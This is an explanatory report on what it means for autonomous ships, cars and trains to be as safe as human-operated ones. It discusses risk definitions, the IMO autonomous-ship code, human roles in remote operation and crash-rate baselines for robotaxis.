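# Designing human interaction with autonomous systems to match the safety of human-operated ones

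## What it means to ask that an autonomous system be as safe as a human-operated one

Equivalent safety is the requirement that a more automated vehicle be at least as safe, on some stated measure, as the conventional version people operate today, with a ship's crew, two airline pilots or a driver at the wheel. Regulators and developers apply the idea to ships, aircraft, cars and trains. Meeting the requirement takes engineering, statistics and a good deal of psychology, because people still do part of the work, often remotely, in almost every system now planned.

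Suppose a small cargo ship carries containers between two ports on the same coast with nobody aboard. Software steers it and runs the engine, and an operator supervises it from a remote operations centre, a control room ashore with a data link to the ship (older papers call it a shore control centre). *Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy* (Veitch, Kaland and Alsos, 2021) describes coastal ships of this class as working in busy channels where navigation is demanding, with navigation marks along the shore and radio contact with traffic services. One real ship of this kind is the all-electric *Marit*, whose builders meant it to cross the Oslofjord in Norway without a crew. *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness) reports that in mid-2026 it still sailed with two people aboard while its operators waited for final approval.

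### What the crew does for safety

On the crewed version of this ship, the officer on the bridge mainly has to avoid collisions and monitor the voyage. Lützhöft and Earthy, in *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping* (2024), stress that these two jobs are closely connected, since turning away from another vessel can run the ship aground. The officer builds a mental picture of the traffic and weather by looking out of the window and reading the radar, the electronic chart and the identity and position signals that ships broadcast. The officer also checks progress against the plan and keeps a contingency plan ready in case something breaks.

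Engineers maintain the machinery and repair it under way, although shipbuilders now design engine rooms to run unattended for periods, with alarms that call someone. If the advanced systems fail, the crew falls back on simpler ones, first electrical, then mechanical, and finally handwheels on the valves. Maritime rules require these backups but are written for ships with someone on board to use them, and an operator forty kilometres away cannot turn a handwheel.

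Crews also check and re-fasten cargo at sea, moor the ship, fight fires and pull people out of the water. The designers of an uncrewed ship have to provide another way of doing each of these jobs, or show that the ship is safe enough without it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping safety, has a new code for autonomous ships that sets requirements in areas including fire safety and search and rescue (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, 2026).

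Crewed ships already use a lot of automation. An autopilot holds the course for much of the voyage, and an alarm system monitors the engine. The safety of conventional operation therefore depends on people and machines together, and comparing "the human" with "the computer" would misrepresent both conventional and autonomous operation.

### Automation, autonomy and levels

Automation means that a machine carries out a function a person would otherwise perform, such as holding a heading. Autonomy means that the machine also handles the situations that arise, within some limits, without asking anyone. IMO counts a ship as autonomous if its builders have designed and verified the technology aboard to control actions without human intervention.

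Remotely operated and autonomous ships can still carry a crew, and NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* points out that the code covers them when they do. A ship can also be uncrewed and have little or no autonomy. *Constrained Autonomy for a Better Human–Automation Interface* gives an unusual historical example, the floating rocket launch platform *L/P Odyssey*. Its operators controlled it remotely during launches, which made it in effect an uncrewed ship in international waters from 1999 to 2014.

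To sort out the combinations, researchers use levels of autonomy. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the first such scale in 1978, with ten steps from fully manual to fully computer-controlled. Veitch and colleagues use an eight-step scale for ships that the Norwegian researcher Ørnulf Rødseth drew up in 2017:

| Level | Label | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct control | The bridge crew controls the ship without decision support |
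| 2 | Decision support | The system advises and the crew decides |
| 3 | Automatic bridge | The system operates the ship while the crew supervises continuously |
| 4 | Periodically unmanned | Shore staff supervise continuously and call the crew if necessary |
| 5 | Remote control | Nobody is aboard; shore staff monitor and control directly |
| 6 | Automatic | Nobody is aboard; the ship runs automatically and shore staff monitor |
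| 7 | Constrained autonomous | Nobody is aboard; the ship is partly autonomous under continuous shore supervision |
| 8 | Fully autonomous | Nobody is aboard and nobody supervises |

The coastal ship is at level 7. It acts alone within set limits and turns to a person for anything outside them. Rødseth and colleagues (2022), in *Levels of autonomy for ships*, consider such constrained autonomy more relevant to ships today than full autonomy.

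The scale is handy, but it is a poor guide to what people have to do. It gives the ship a single number, although a voyage has easy and hard stretches and the division of work may change between them. Shore operators may supervise on one leg and steer on the next, which Ramos, Thieme and colleagues (2020) call a dynamic level of autonomy in *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety*.

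A worse problem is that the table misleadingly makes the human role look less important at each higher level. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, draw on a meeting of thirty specialists in Dublin and the workshops before it. They report that people may have fewer tasks at the higher levels, but the remaining tasks can demand more attention and matter more for safety. Operators who take little part in normal running also get less practice at dealing with the unexpected. This is expert judgement rather than measurement, but the mechanism is plausible enough that a designer should not read "level 7" as "the operator has little to do".

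*Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* proposes replacing the single number with three factors: how complex the operation is, how much of it the machine does, and where the responsible operators are, on board or ashore. These factors give a fuller description, but they leave out how many ships one operator watches and how quickly the operator must act, both of which directly affect safety.

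### The roles that people keep

Around the coastal ship people keep at least five roles: supervisor, remote controller, fallback, maintainer and designer.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) treats supervision and remote control of a ship as separate modes of operation. A supervisor monitors the ship and intervenes only when needed, while a remote controller steers it in real time. There are gradations between these modes. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) distinguishes strategic control, where an operator instructs a whole fleet, tactical control, where the operator influences the short-term decisions of one ship's automation, and direct control of the ship's functions. Telling the ship to pass behind a ferry would be tactical control, while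 moving its rudder would be direct control.

The fallback is the person who takes over when the automation cannot handle a situation. Zhang and colleagues describe two types. A backup operator keeps assessing the incoming information and decides whether to take control, while a passive operator stands by until the system signals for help. A passive operator therefore offers no protection against an error that the software fails to detect.

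Maintainers keep the machinery working, but with nobody aboard, most hands-on repair has to wait until the ship is in port. Part of the engineer's job has already moved ashore on some crewed ships. Krogness reports that one chief engineer in a remote operations centre oversees three of them. Designers take over some of the judgement an officer used to exercise on the spot, because they decide months or years beforehand what the ship will do when a radar fails in fog.

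One person can pass through several of these roles in a few minutes. In the fleet system that Krogness describes, operators normally see only the most critical information about several ships. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts them and fills the screens with a full picture of that ship. If several ships have trouble at once, another crew takes over some of them. Under the new code, however, legal responsibility for the ship stays with the master (the legal term for the captain) at all times, even when the master is ashore.

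### Envelope, handover, fallback state and risk

The operational envelope is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate, including the area, weather, traffic and speed. For the coastal ship, it might be one charted route in waves of up to two metres. Car engineers use the term "operational design domain", which covers only the automation. Thieme and colleagues note that a ship's operational envelope also includes operation under human control. Some conditions, such as fog, are beyond anyone's control and can worsen mid-voyage, so the designers must also decide what the ship does when it is outside its envelope.

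An autonomous system that cannot continue can transfer control to a person, or it can put itself in a fallback state, such as stopping or holding position. A transfer of control between the machine and a person, in either direction, is called a handover. Designs often combine handovers with fallback states. In the ship concepts that Veitch and colleagues describe, a ship that cannot solve a navigation problem goes into a safe state and stays there until shore operators have resolved the problem and handed control back.

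Whether stopping is safe depends on where the vehicle is. In June 2022, more than half a dozen driverless taxis stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees moved them by hand. That September, another stopped on streetcar tracks and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes. Nobody was hurt, but Thieme and colleagues cite both cases as evidence that simply stopping is not always the safest response to a failure. A cargo ship holding position in a narrow channel, with a tanker coming up behind it, would be in much greater danger.

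Risk combines how often something happens with how bad it is. If accidents of type *i* occur with frequency *f<sub>i</sub>* per year and each causes harm *c<sub>i</sub>*, the expected harm per year is

*R* = Σ *f<sub>i</sub>* × *c<sub>i</sub>*

Suppose that a crewed fleet has ten minor accidents a year, each with a harm of 1, and one disaster a century with a harm of 100. Then *R* = 10 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 11. An uncrewed fleet with only two minor accidents a year, but a disaster about every eleven years, has the same *R*, since 2 × 1 + 0.09 × 100 = 11. These figures are invented, but Thieme and colleagues warn that everyday accidents could become rarer while new hazards, such as hacking and lost connections, make the worst case worse. Whether two such fleets are "equally safe" depends on which measure people choose.

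### Judging people and machine together

Human-system interaction in autonomy (H-SIA) means both the joint behaviour of the people, software and equipment in an autonomous system and a method for analysing that behaviour. Ramos, Thieme and colleagues (2020) argue in *A generic approach to analysing failures in human–system interaction in autonomy* that the usual safety methods often cover only one aspect of the system, such as human reliability, software failures or equipment reliability.

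A ship can crash even when every part of its system passes its own test. For example, the software might flag every object that it cannot identify, ninety seconds before the ship would hit it, and the data link might pass on the alarm at once. Trials might also show that operators reliably understand the situation and steer clear within two minutes. If an operator needs the full two minutes, the ship will hit the object thirty seconds before they finish. Testing the components separately would never reveal this problem, because each one meets its specification.

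An accident of roughly this form happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test car with an automated driving system killed a pedestrian. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not predict her path correctly or slow down. It was designed to rely on the driver aboard to take control, but the driver was looking at her phone. The software's weakness was dangerous only because the backup was weak too, so neither failure alone explains the crash.

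Equivalence is therefore a claim about the whole arrangement. The comparison is between a crewed ship, with its autopilot and alarms, and an uncrewed ship, with its software, data link, operators and maintenance staff. It also includes how many other ships those operators have to watch at the same time.

### How the idea took hold in shipping

The requirement of equal safety is older than autonomous ships. Maritime safety rules prescribe particular equipment and arrangements, but they have long let national authorities accept a novel design if its builder can show that it is equally safe. An uncrewed ship departs from the prescribed design in unusually many ways. IMO kept this principle in the code for autonomous ships that it adopted in May 2026, which is voluntary for now and sets the safety expected of a conventional ship as the standard.

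Engineers had been working towards such ships for decades. Japan ran a project on remote control of ships from 1982 to 1988. The first large study of uncrewed merchant ships, the European Union's MUNIN project, ran from 2012 to 2015. Many concepts followed, of which the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* is probably the best known. Much of the enthusiasm rested on the claim that removing the crew would remove human error. Earthy, Lützhöft and colleagues (2019), in *Human-centred maritime autonomy*, replied that the problems would move ashore, where different people would make different mistakes, possibly with worse consequences. When they asked industry experts what skills the new operators would need, some of the answers contradicted each other and some included abilities that humans do not have.

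Lützhöft and Earthy describe the following years as a retreat from hype. In their account, technologists pushed for rapid development and much of the industry struggled to follow. Experience then revealed the limitations, the risks and the lack of a general business case, and the aim narrowed to using automation to support people at sea and ashore. Both are human-factors specialists who had argued for this view all along, so their account is not neutral, but other evidence is consistent with it. *Analyzing the Feasibility of an Unmanned Cargo Ship for Different Operational Phases* (2023) found a fully unmanned cargo ship infeasible at the time but predicted that some tasks could be automated within five years. The backers of the three Norwegian ships that share a chief engineer are also proceeding in stages, and want to move the navigator ashore next and then the captain.

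The ambition remains, though. Håvard Nordahl of the research institute SINTEF Ocean, which helped develop the fleet system, told Krogness that ships need to become independent enough for one crew to oversee several. The hoped-for savings depend on sharing a crew in this way, and the safety question arises because the ships would then share an operator's attention.

Showing that the coastal ship is as safe as crewed ships starts with defining which ships it must match and on what measure of safety. Analysts then measure how safe those ships are with their present crews. Next, the designers allocate each of the crew's jobs to software, to people ashore or to a maintenance visit in port, and design the displays, alarms and handovers that the allocation requires. They assess the joint system before the ship sails, and once it is in service they monitor whether it performs as they assumed. They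 usually have to repeat some steps. For example, if the assessment shows that an operator needs two minutes for a job but has only ninety seconds, the designers have to reallocate the job.

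## Ways to define equivalent safety

"At least as safe as a crewed ship" has four main meanings. It can require that the total risk be no higher than before, that the new system be no worse overall than an existing one that regulators already accept, that the machine behave as a careful human would, or that each safety task be done at least as well as people do it now. A design can meet one definition and fail another, so anyone who claims equivalence has to say which definition they are using.

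### Equal total risk

The most literal definition compares frequency times consequence, summed over all types of accident:

Σ *f*<sub>new</sub> × *c*<sub>new</sub> ≤ Σ *f*<sub>old</sub> × *c*<sub>old</sub>

IMO's guidelines for approving alternative designs define safety as the absence of unacceptable levels of risk. *Damage stability requirements for autonomous ships based on equivalent safety* (de Vos, Hekkenberg and Koelman, 2020) applies this idea to the rules on damage stability. It calculates how much a cargo ship's chance of sinking after a collision could be allowed to rise if the ship had no crew aboard.

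The rule comes from SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety. It requires builders to divide the hull into watertight compartments, and it scores the result with an index *A*:

*A* = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* × *s<sub>i</sub>*

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that a collision floods a particular compartment or group of compartments and no others, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the ship then stays afloat. *A* is roughly the chance of surviving a collision and must reach a required value, *R*.

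De Vos and colleagues estimated the loss from a ship collision in money. They valued a container of cargo at €40,000, removal of the wreck at twice the price of a new ship, and a life at €6.25 million. Accident records for general cargo ships from 2000 to 2012 list 211 deaths in 680 collisions, or 0.31 per collision. For a 90-metre ship with a crew of ten, the expected loss was €15.9 million per collision, of which €1.9 million was for loss of life.

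Removing the crew eliminates the €1.9 million. Lowering *A* from 0.445 to 0.362 then adds enough cost from extra sinkings to bring the total back to €15.9 million. By this definition, the uncrewed ship is exactly as safe as the crewed one, although it would sink in 64% of collisions instead of 56%. The lower stability requirement would let it carry nine more containers.

The team compared only the risk per collision, but their figures can also be used to calculate how many more collisions a ship with nobody aboard could have without exceeding the crewed ship's yearly loss. If the hull stays as it is, the loss per collision falls from €15.9 million to €13.9 million, so the ship could have 15.9 ÷ 13.9 = 1.14 times as many collisions. This result depends heavily on when crews die, which the accident records do not show. The last column below repeats the calculation for the team's other assumptions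 about deaths.

| Assumption about deaths | Expected cost of deaths per collision | Index *A* allowed without a crew | Extra collisions allowed if the hull is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all collisions | €1.94 million | 0.362 | 14% |
| Only when the ship sinks | €9.51 million | 0.038 | 68% |
| Only when the ship stays afloat | €0.97 million | 0.404 | 7% |
| Spread evenly, at the rate for container ships | €0.08 million | 0.442 | 0.6% |

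A ship with an index of 0.038 would almost always sink. Depending on a gap in the records, the method can be used to justify either that index or practically no change, so it is not yet fit for setting a rule.

A deeper problem with allowing more collisions is that the calculation counts the ship's own crew but nobody on the vessel it hits. Allowing 14 per cent more collisions would keep the calculated total the same while shifting risk from professional seafarers to ferry passengers or a family in a sailing boat. A fair total has to include these people, but even that total could hide the shift. A sensible extra condition is that the risk to people outside the ship must not rise. More accidents might then be tolerable only if they damage just the ship and its cargo.

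### No worse than a reference system

French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". The overall risk of a new guided transport system, such as a driverless metro, must be no higher than that of an equivalent existing system. The word "overall" allows trade-offs, so a new system might be acceptable even if more passengers get caught in the doors, provided that fewer trains collide.

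Comparing a new system with an existing one is similar to requiring equal total risk, but engineers can often make the comparison without calculating the total. If a new signalling system works like the old one in every respect that matters, they can rely on the similarity and analyse only the differences.

EU Regulation 402/2013, which governs how railway companies assess significant changes, sets conditions for such comparisons. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, and it must still qualify for approval today. It also needs similar functions and interfaces, and must run under similar operating and environmental conditions. Where the new system deviates from it, the company has to show by other means that safety is at least as good. (The regulation also accepts compliance with a recognised code of practice, or an explicit estimate of the risk, in place of a reference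 system.)

A crewed ship on the same route would be the natural reference for the coastal ship. It sails in the same weather and traffic, and its hull and engine may be nearly identical. The functions and interfaces differ, however, because cameras, software and a data link replace an officer on the bridge of the coastal ship. The comparison therefore works well for the hull and engine, which were not the safety concern, but the developer still has to estimate the risk for navigation and supervision.

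The choice of reference ship also changes the standard. De Vos and colleagues analysed two other ships. One was a concept design with a survival index of about 0.57, well above its required 0.507. The other was a container ship designed before 2009 under older rules, with an index of 0.520, although a new ship of its length would need 0.579. A developer who had to match the concept design would face a stricter test than the law sets for crewed ships, while one who could match the older ship would face a weaker test. The EU's condition that the reference must still qualify for approval would exclude the older ship.

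A reference system provides no benchmark for hazards it never had. A conventional coastal ship has no remote-control link for an attacker to hijack, so a standard of "no worse than the conventional ship" includes no allowance for that risk, and the developer has to reduce other risks to offset it.

### Conduct like that of a competent and careful human

Road regulators, by contrast, have mostly compared how the machine drives with how a good driver would. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without the driver's constant attention. Such a system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The regulation includes a model of a competent and careful human driver for deciding which collisions are preventable.

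When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 metres per second squared. If the automated car is closing on the other car at 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver brakes, by about 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by about 4 metres at full braking. If the gap was more than 21 metres when the other car began to cut in, the model driver would have avoided the crash, so the automated car must avoid it too.

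An engineer can run this test on a computer, one situation at a time, without waiting for accidents to accumulate. Thieme and colleagues report that specialists at the Dublin workshop had doubts, noting that drivers differ greatly by age, experience and country. Typical behaviour is easier to describe where highly trained people follow set procedures, as in a nuclear power plant. The model also leaves out some of what careful drivers do, such as slowing down when cars in the next lane look likely to cut in.

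Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets standards for both conduct and results. It requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: that automated vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads be safer with these vehicles than without them. A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. The Act therefore sets a higher standard than matching today's accident rate. UN working groups have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems of all kinds, intended for a vote in June 2026. It relies less on fixed test manoeuvres and more on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the manufacturer submits and then updates with reports from the road.

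The international collision regulations set a standard of conduct for shipping. They specify when ships must give way and require good seamanship. An assessor could put the coastal ship and an experienced officer through the same simulated crossing and compare their decisions. But good conduct in each encounter is weak evidence of safety from failures that arise elsewhere, such as a software update that disables the sensors on every ship in the fleet at once.

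### Each function performed at least as well as people perform it now

The developer can also go through the crew's jobs one by one. If *q<sub>j</sub>* is the probability of failing at safety function *j*, the test is

*q<sub>j</sub>*<sup>new</sup> ≤ *q<sub>j</sub>*<sup>old</sup> for every function *j*

Comparing each safety function separately is stricter than comparing totals, because a better lookout cannot make up for worse firefighting. It also has the practical advantage of making designers list what the crew does. For example, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) requires some means to detect, confirm and locate a fire, and specifies that detection and confirmation should be independent of each other. On a crewed ship, confirmation often means that someone walks down and looks. An uncrewed ship needs something like a camera on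 a separate circuit from the smoke detector.

A new ship can pass on every function and still be less safe than a crewed one. Suppose a crewed ship has a collision only if the lookout and a separate backup both fail, and each fails independently in one dangerous encounter in 100. Both then fail in one encounter in 10,000. On the new ship, each function fails in one encounter in 200, but both depend on the same camera and always fail together. Collisions are therefore 50 times as frequent, even though each function fails half as often.

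The list will also be incomplete, because job descriptions leave out tasks such as noticing that the engine sounds odd. Some functions, such as keeping the data link working, have no human predecessor to match, so designers have to find a standard for them elsewhere.

The test can also be needlessly strict. A ship with no crew does not need to meet a crewed ship's evacuation time, and a designer who tried to match it would spend money without protecting anyone. A similar question arose in the European study of airliners with one pilot during cruise, which had to consider which of the second pilot's jobs needed to be replaced.

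### Fixed numerical targets

All four definitions depend on how people or existing systems perform. A fixed target does not. The required subdivision index is one. For cargo ships over 100 metres long it is

*R* = 1 − 128 ÷ (*L* + 152)

where *L* is the ship's length in metres. A 152-metre ship has to reach 0.579 however good or bad its crew may be. Aviation authorities similarly require that a failure condition that would be catastrophic for a large airliner occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and a 2015 amendment to the EU rail regulation introduced the same order of frequency for some technical functions.

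Fixed targets are convenient because designers know the number from the start and do not need to measure a human baseline. The number also stays the same when conventional operation becomes safer or more dangerous. But it may not measure what it appears to measure. De Vos and colleagues point out that the index implies that, for most ships, at least 30% of collisions should cause sinking, while in the accident records 11% or fewer did. They still consider the index useful for comparing one ship with another.

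Fixed targets also tend to cover equipment rather than human error. An engineer can show that the coastal ship's steering gear meets a demanding failure-rate target without knowing how often an operator will misread the display. These targets work best as requirements for individual parts, within a broader argument that the whole system is safe.

### What the IMO's code requires

The IMO code's standard is the safety expected of a conventional ship, and the chapters on purpose, approval and risk assessment all repeat it. This is closest to the reference-system definition, with the conventional ship as the reference. But the code does not specify which conventional ship, or whether to count deaths, sinkings, spills or all of them together. It also sets no overall numerical limit, and its definition of intolerable risk as neither negligible nor tolerable does not help much.

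Even "expected" is ambiguous. It could mean the level of safety the rules demand of a conventional ship with a rested and properly trained crew, or the level conventional ships achieve in practice, which can be quite different.

Below this general standard, the code uses parts of the other definitions. It sets separate goals for navigation, connectivity, fire safety, search and rescue, and other functions. A ship can satisfy a function's requirements by achieving the performance that the code lists, or by meeting existing IMO rules where those fit and the listed performance for the rest. Both options compare the ship mostly with written requirements and seldom with how well crews do the job. Navigation must also follow the collision regulations, which add a standard of conduct.

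The code does not adopt the trade-off that de Vos and colleagues explored. It keeps the existing SOLAS subdivision rules for autonomous ships, so a ship with no one aboard must meet the same standard for staying afloat as a crewed one.

In practice, the level of safety emerges from an approval process. The applicant and the national maritime authority agree on the evaluation criteria and then work through five steps, which can overlap and repeat:

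1. **Preliminary design development.** The applicant describes the planned operation, makes a first risk assessment, and drafts an "approval basis", which the authority has to approve.
2. **Preliminary design approval.** The applicant assesses the risks of every function that autonomy or remote control affects, and shows how people and machines share the tasks in normal operation and emergencies. A gap analysis lists the departures from existing rules and justifies the alternatives as equivalent. The applicant also submits a plan for testing.
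3. **Testing.** Simulation may support trials of the full ship but cannot replace them. The authority can issue a provisional certificate for a limited period and area.
4. **Final approval.** The applicant submits the test results with a summary of the equivalence justifications.
5. **Operation.** The authority can attach conditions, and if the operation changes, the applicant has to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

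For the coastal ship, the gap analysis would contain the detailed argument for equivalence. The entry on engine-room fires, for example, might list the lack of a firefighting party, describe a remotely operated gas system, and cite a test of it. If the company wants the same operator to supervise a second ship, IMO notes that the authority may need to review the assumptions behind the original approval.

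This process suits designs that nobody has built before. But because the common standard is not quantified, two authorities could in good faith accept quite different levels of risk. It is also hard to prove that an approved ship has failed to meet the standard.

The voluntary code, which took effect on 1 July 2026, is written for cargo ships under SOLAS. These are generally ships on international voyages, so a ship that sails only between ports in one country would normally come under national rules, though national authorities can still use the code for it. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) lays out the next steps. The organisation's safety committee plans to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to develop a framework for an "experience-building phase". Work on a mandatory code is due in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force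 on 1 January 2032.

DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary of the meeting by a company that certifies ships, reports that the 2032 date is the earliest planned and that the committee recognised it may have to revisit the date. It also reports that the committee can adopt the mandatory code before completing the experience-building phase. Governments may therefore make the standard binding before they know how safe ships approved under it have been.

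### Expected deaths and the worst case

An invented example puts numbers on the Dublin workshop's warning about rarer accidents and worse disasters. Conventional operation has 100 accidents a year, each of which kills one person. An autonomous fleet has only 50 such accidents, but each year there is also a 2% chance of a common-mode failure, a single fault that affects many vehicles at once, which would kill 2,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

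50 + 0.02 × 2,000 = 90

The autonomous fleet is 10% safer by expected deaths, which average 90 a year. But in 98 years out of 100 about 50 people die, and in each of the other two about 2,050 die. The chance of at least one such disaster in 30 years is 1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 45%.

This claim to be safer is fragile, because the two systems are equally safe if the yearly chance of disaster is 2.5% rather than 2%. Nobody could reliably tell those two rates apart for a failure that has never happened. The operating record would not help much at first, because there is an 82% chance that the first ten years pass without a disaster, and the fleet would then appear to have halved deaths. Proving parity on ordinary accidents is also difficult, since it can take an enormous amount of driving.

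This fleet passes on equal total risk, and it passes under GAMAB if "overall" means expected deaths. Every vehicle might also pass a test of careful driving, since the fault lies in something they share and may never appear in a single encounter. The function-by-function test could miss the fault too, because staying independent of other vehicles is not a function that any driver performs. Human drivers are independent because they are different people, so although they make many mistakes, they do not all make the same one at the same moment.

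One response is to give large accidents extra weight by raising each death toll to a power *a* before adding it up:

*R<sub>a</sub>* = Σ *f<sub>i</sub>* × *c<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup>*

With *a* = 1, this is the expected number of deaths. The conventional system scores 100 for any *a*, because each of its accidents kills one person. The autonomous fleet scores worse than that once *a* exceeds about 1.03, so even a slight aversion to disasters reverses the ranking of the two systems.

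People disagree about whether this aversion is justified. A death is as bad for the victim in a small accident as in a large one, and a regulator who rejects the autonomous fleet accepts ten more expected deaths a year. But a disaster can overwhelm rescue services and hospitals, and it may stop the whole fleet at once, along with everything that depends on it. The strongest reason for caution here is probably that the case for the fleet depends on the 2% figure, which is a guess, whereas the figure of 50 ordinary deaths can be checked within a few years.

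A regulator can address this without settling the philosophical question by requiring both that expected harm does not rise and that no single fault can disable more than a set number of vehicles. Staggered software updates and separate backup systems would then count towards approval even if they barely changed the estimated average harm. The IMO's code partly addresses the problem. Its risk assessment must consider events that affect several systems at once, and abnormal conditions on more than one ship must trigger an alarm, but neither provision limits how many ships one fault may affect.

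### Parity or better

People also disagree about whether matching conventional operation is the right safety target. The Dublin workshop objected that one reason to develop autonomous systems is to improve safety, so designing them only to be "as safe as current systems" could waste much of the benefit. Thieme and colleagues add that considerably safer systems could win more public trust.

A minimum allows companies to do better, but safety costs money, and they can trade any margin above the minimum for something else. In the calculation by de Vos and colleagues, removing the crew made the ship less risky, and parity then allowed the owner to exchange the whole gain for a weaker hull and nine containers. So the workshop's concern is well founded wherever a rule permits such trade-offs.

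A rule can remedy this without a much higher threshold by setting parity as the minimum and also requiring any further improvement that is reasonably practicable, a test used in British workplace safety law. The IMO code similarly calls for designers to eliminate hazards wherever possible and mitigate the rest as needed.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argue against delaying automated cars until they are much safer than human drivers. They modelled road deaths in the United States if the cars were introduced when 10% safer than the average human driver, and if they were introduced only when 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all of the several hundred scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over the following decades.

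This is a strong argument against demanding near perfection, but it depends on how the cars improve. Suppose that human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, and that an automated fleet introduced now would cause 90 in its first year and five fewer each year after that. Over ten years it would cause 675 deaths, against 1,000 with human drivers. If the developers instead spent three years on simulation and supervised trials, and the fleet then caused 60 deaths in its first year and improved at the same rate, the ten-year total would be 615, including the 300 deaths during the wait. The delay would save lives in this example, but whether it does in practice depends mainly on how much faster a system improves in public service than in trials, which may differ a lot between millions of cars and a handful of ships.

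Kalra and Groves also start from 10% better than average, slightly above parity, and they use average death rates. The fleet with the 2% chance of disaster had the same 10% advantage. Their argument for starting early is much weaker when a small estimated gain comes with a large and poorly understood worst case.

The public seems to want more than equivalent safety. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for the same share of respondents to tolerate them. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found part of the explanation in larger surveys. Many people believe they drive better than average, so a car that only matches the average seems less safe to them than their own driving.

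Some of those people are wrong about their driving, but the reasoning is sound for those who are right. A sober, careful driver who switches to a car of average safety takes on more risk. This is a good reason to compare automated cars with careful drivers, as British law does, but it does not by itself justify a factor of four or five. People's answers to hypothetical questions may also change once they have used the technology.

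Applying the factor to the coastal ship would be a mistake, because the surveys asked people about road traffic and the ship will have nobody aboard. The people it endangers are on the ferries, fishing boats and yachts around it. They do not choose how the ship is operated and get little of the money it saves, so they can reasonably claim that their risk should not increase, whatever happens to the total risk.

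## Measuring the safety of the human-operated system

A baseline is the rate at which conventional operation produces bad outcomes for a given amount of use. To calculate one, an analyst has to choose which outcomes to count, how to measure use, which conditions to include and whose performance to take as the standard. Each choice can greatly change the rate that the autonomous system has to match.

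American robotaxis are the best-documented example. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. Collision Repair Mag reports that human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles (4.06 per million miles), while Waymo's cars had 64 comparable crashes in almost 50 million miles (1.28 per million). Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Both rates count vehicles involved, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice.

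### Which accidents to count

Those 64 crashes are a small part of what Waymo reported. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report any physical contact, however slight. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counts 455 driverless Waymo incidents on public roads for 2021 to 2024. Over the same mileage, that is about 9 per million miles, more than twice the human rate. Whether the cars appear much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers therefore depends on whether minor contacts are counted.

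Human drivers, meanwhile, leave a lot out. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. One correction is to scale up the human figure. If a share *u* of crashes goes unreported, then

true rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − *u*)

With *u* = 0.5, the human rate rises from 4.06 to about 8.1, close to Waymo's 9. But as Teoh and colleagues point out, this method assumes that the crashes people don't report resemble the minor contacts that companies had to report. Analysts can avoid this assumption by counting only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, but this leaves far fewer cases. Others replace police records with insurance claims or recordings from instrumented cars, which cover fewer places and periods.

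In an IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues read every crash report the companies filed and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They judged 21.6% of 736 crashes, from all companies, to be reportable or possibly reportable. Jang had a language model apply similar written criteria and got 26.8%. If Waymo's count of such crashes rose in proportion, its rate would be about 1.6 per million miles, which is 61% below the human rate instead of 68%.

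The conclusion holds despite that disagreement, but both methods rely on accounts written by the companies. Of 512 crashes for which the official form named a police agency, Jang's model classified 240 as not reportable, nearly always because the written account did not mention the police.

Comparing injuries can overstate how well driverless cars drive, because many of them travel with no passenger to hurt. In Jang's comparison, 28% of crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those involving human-driven cars. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars do reduce the number of people hurt, but that reduction is not evidence of better driving.

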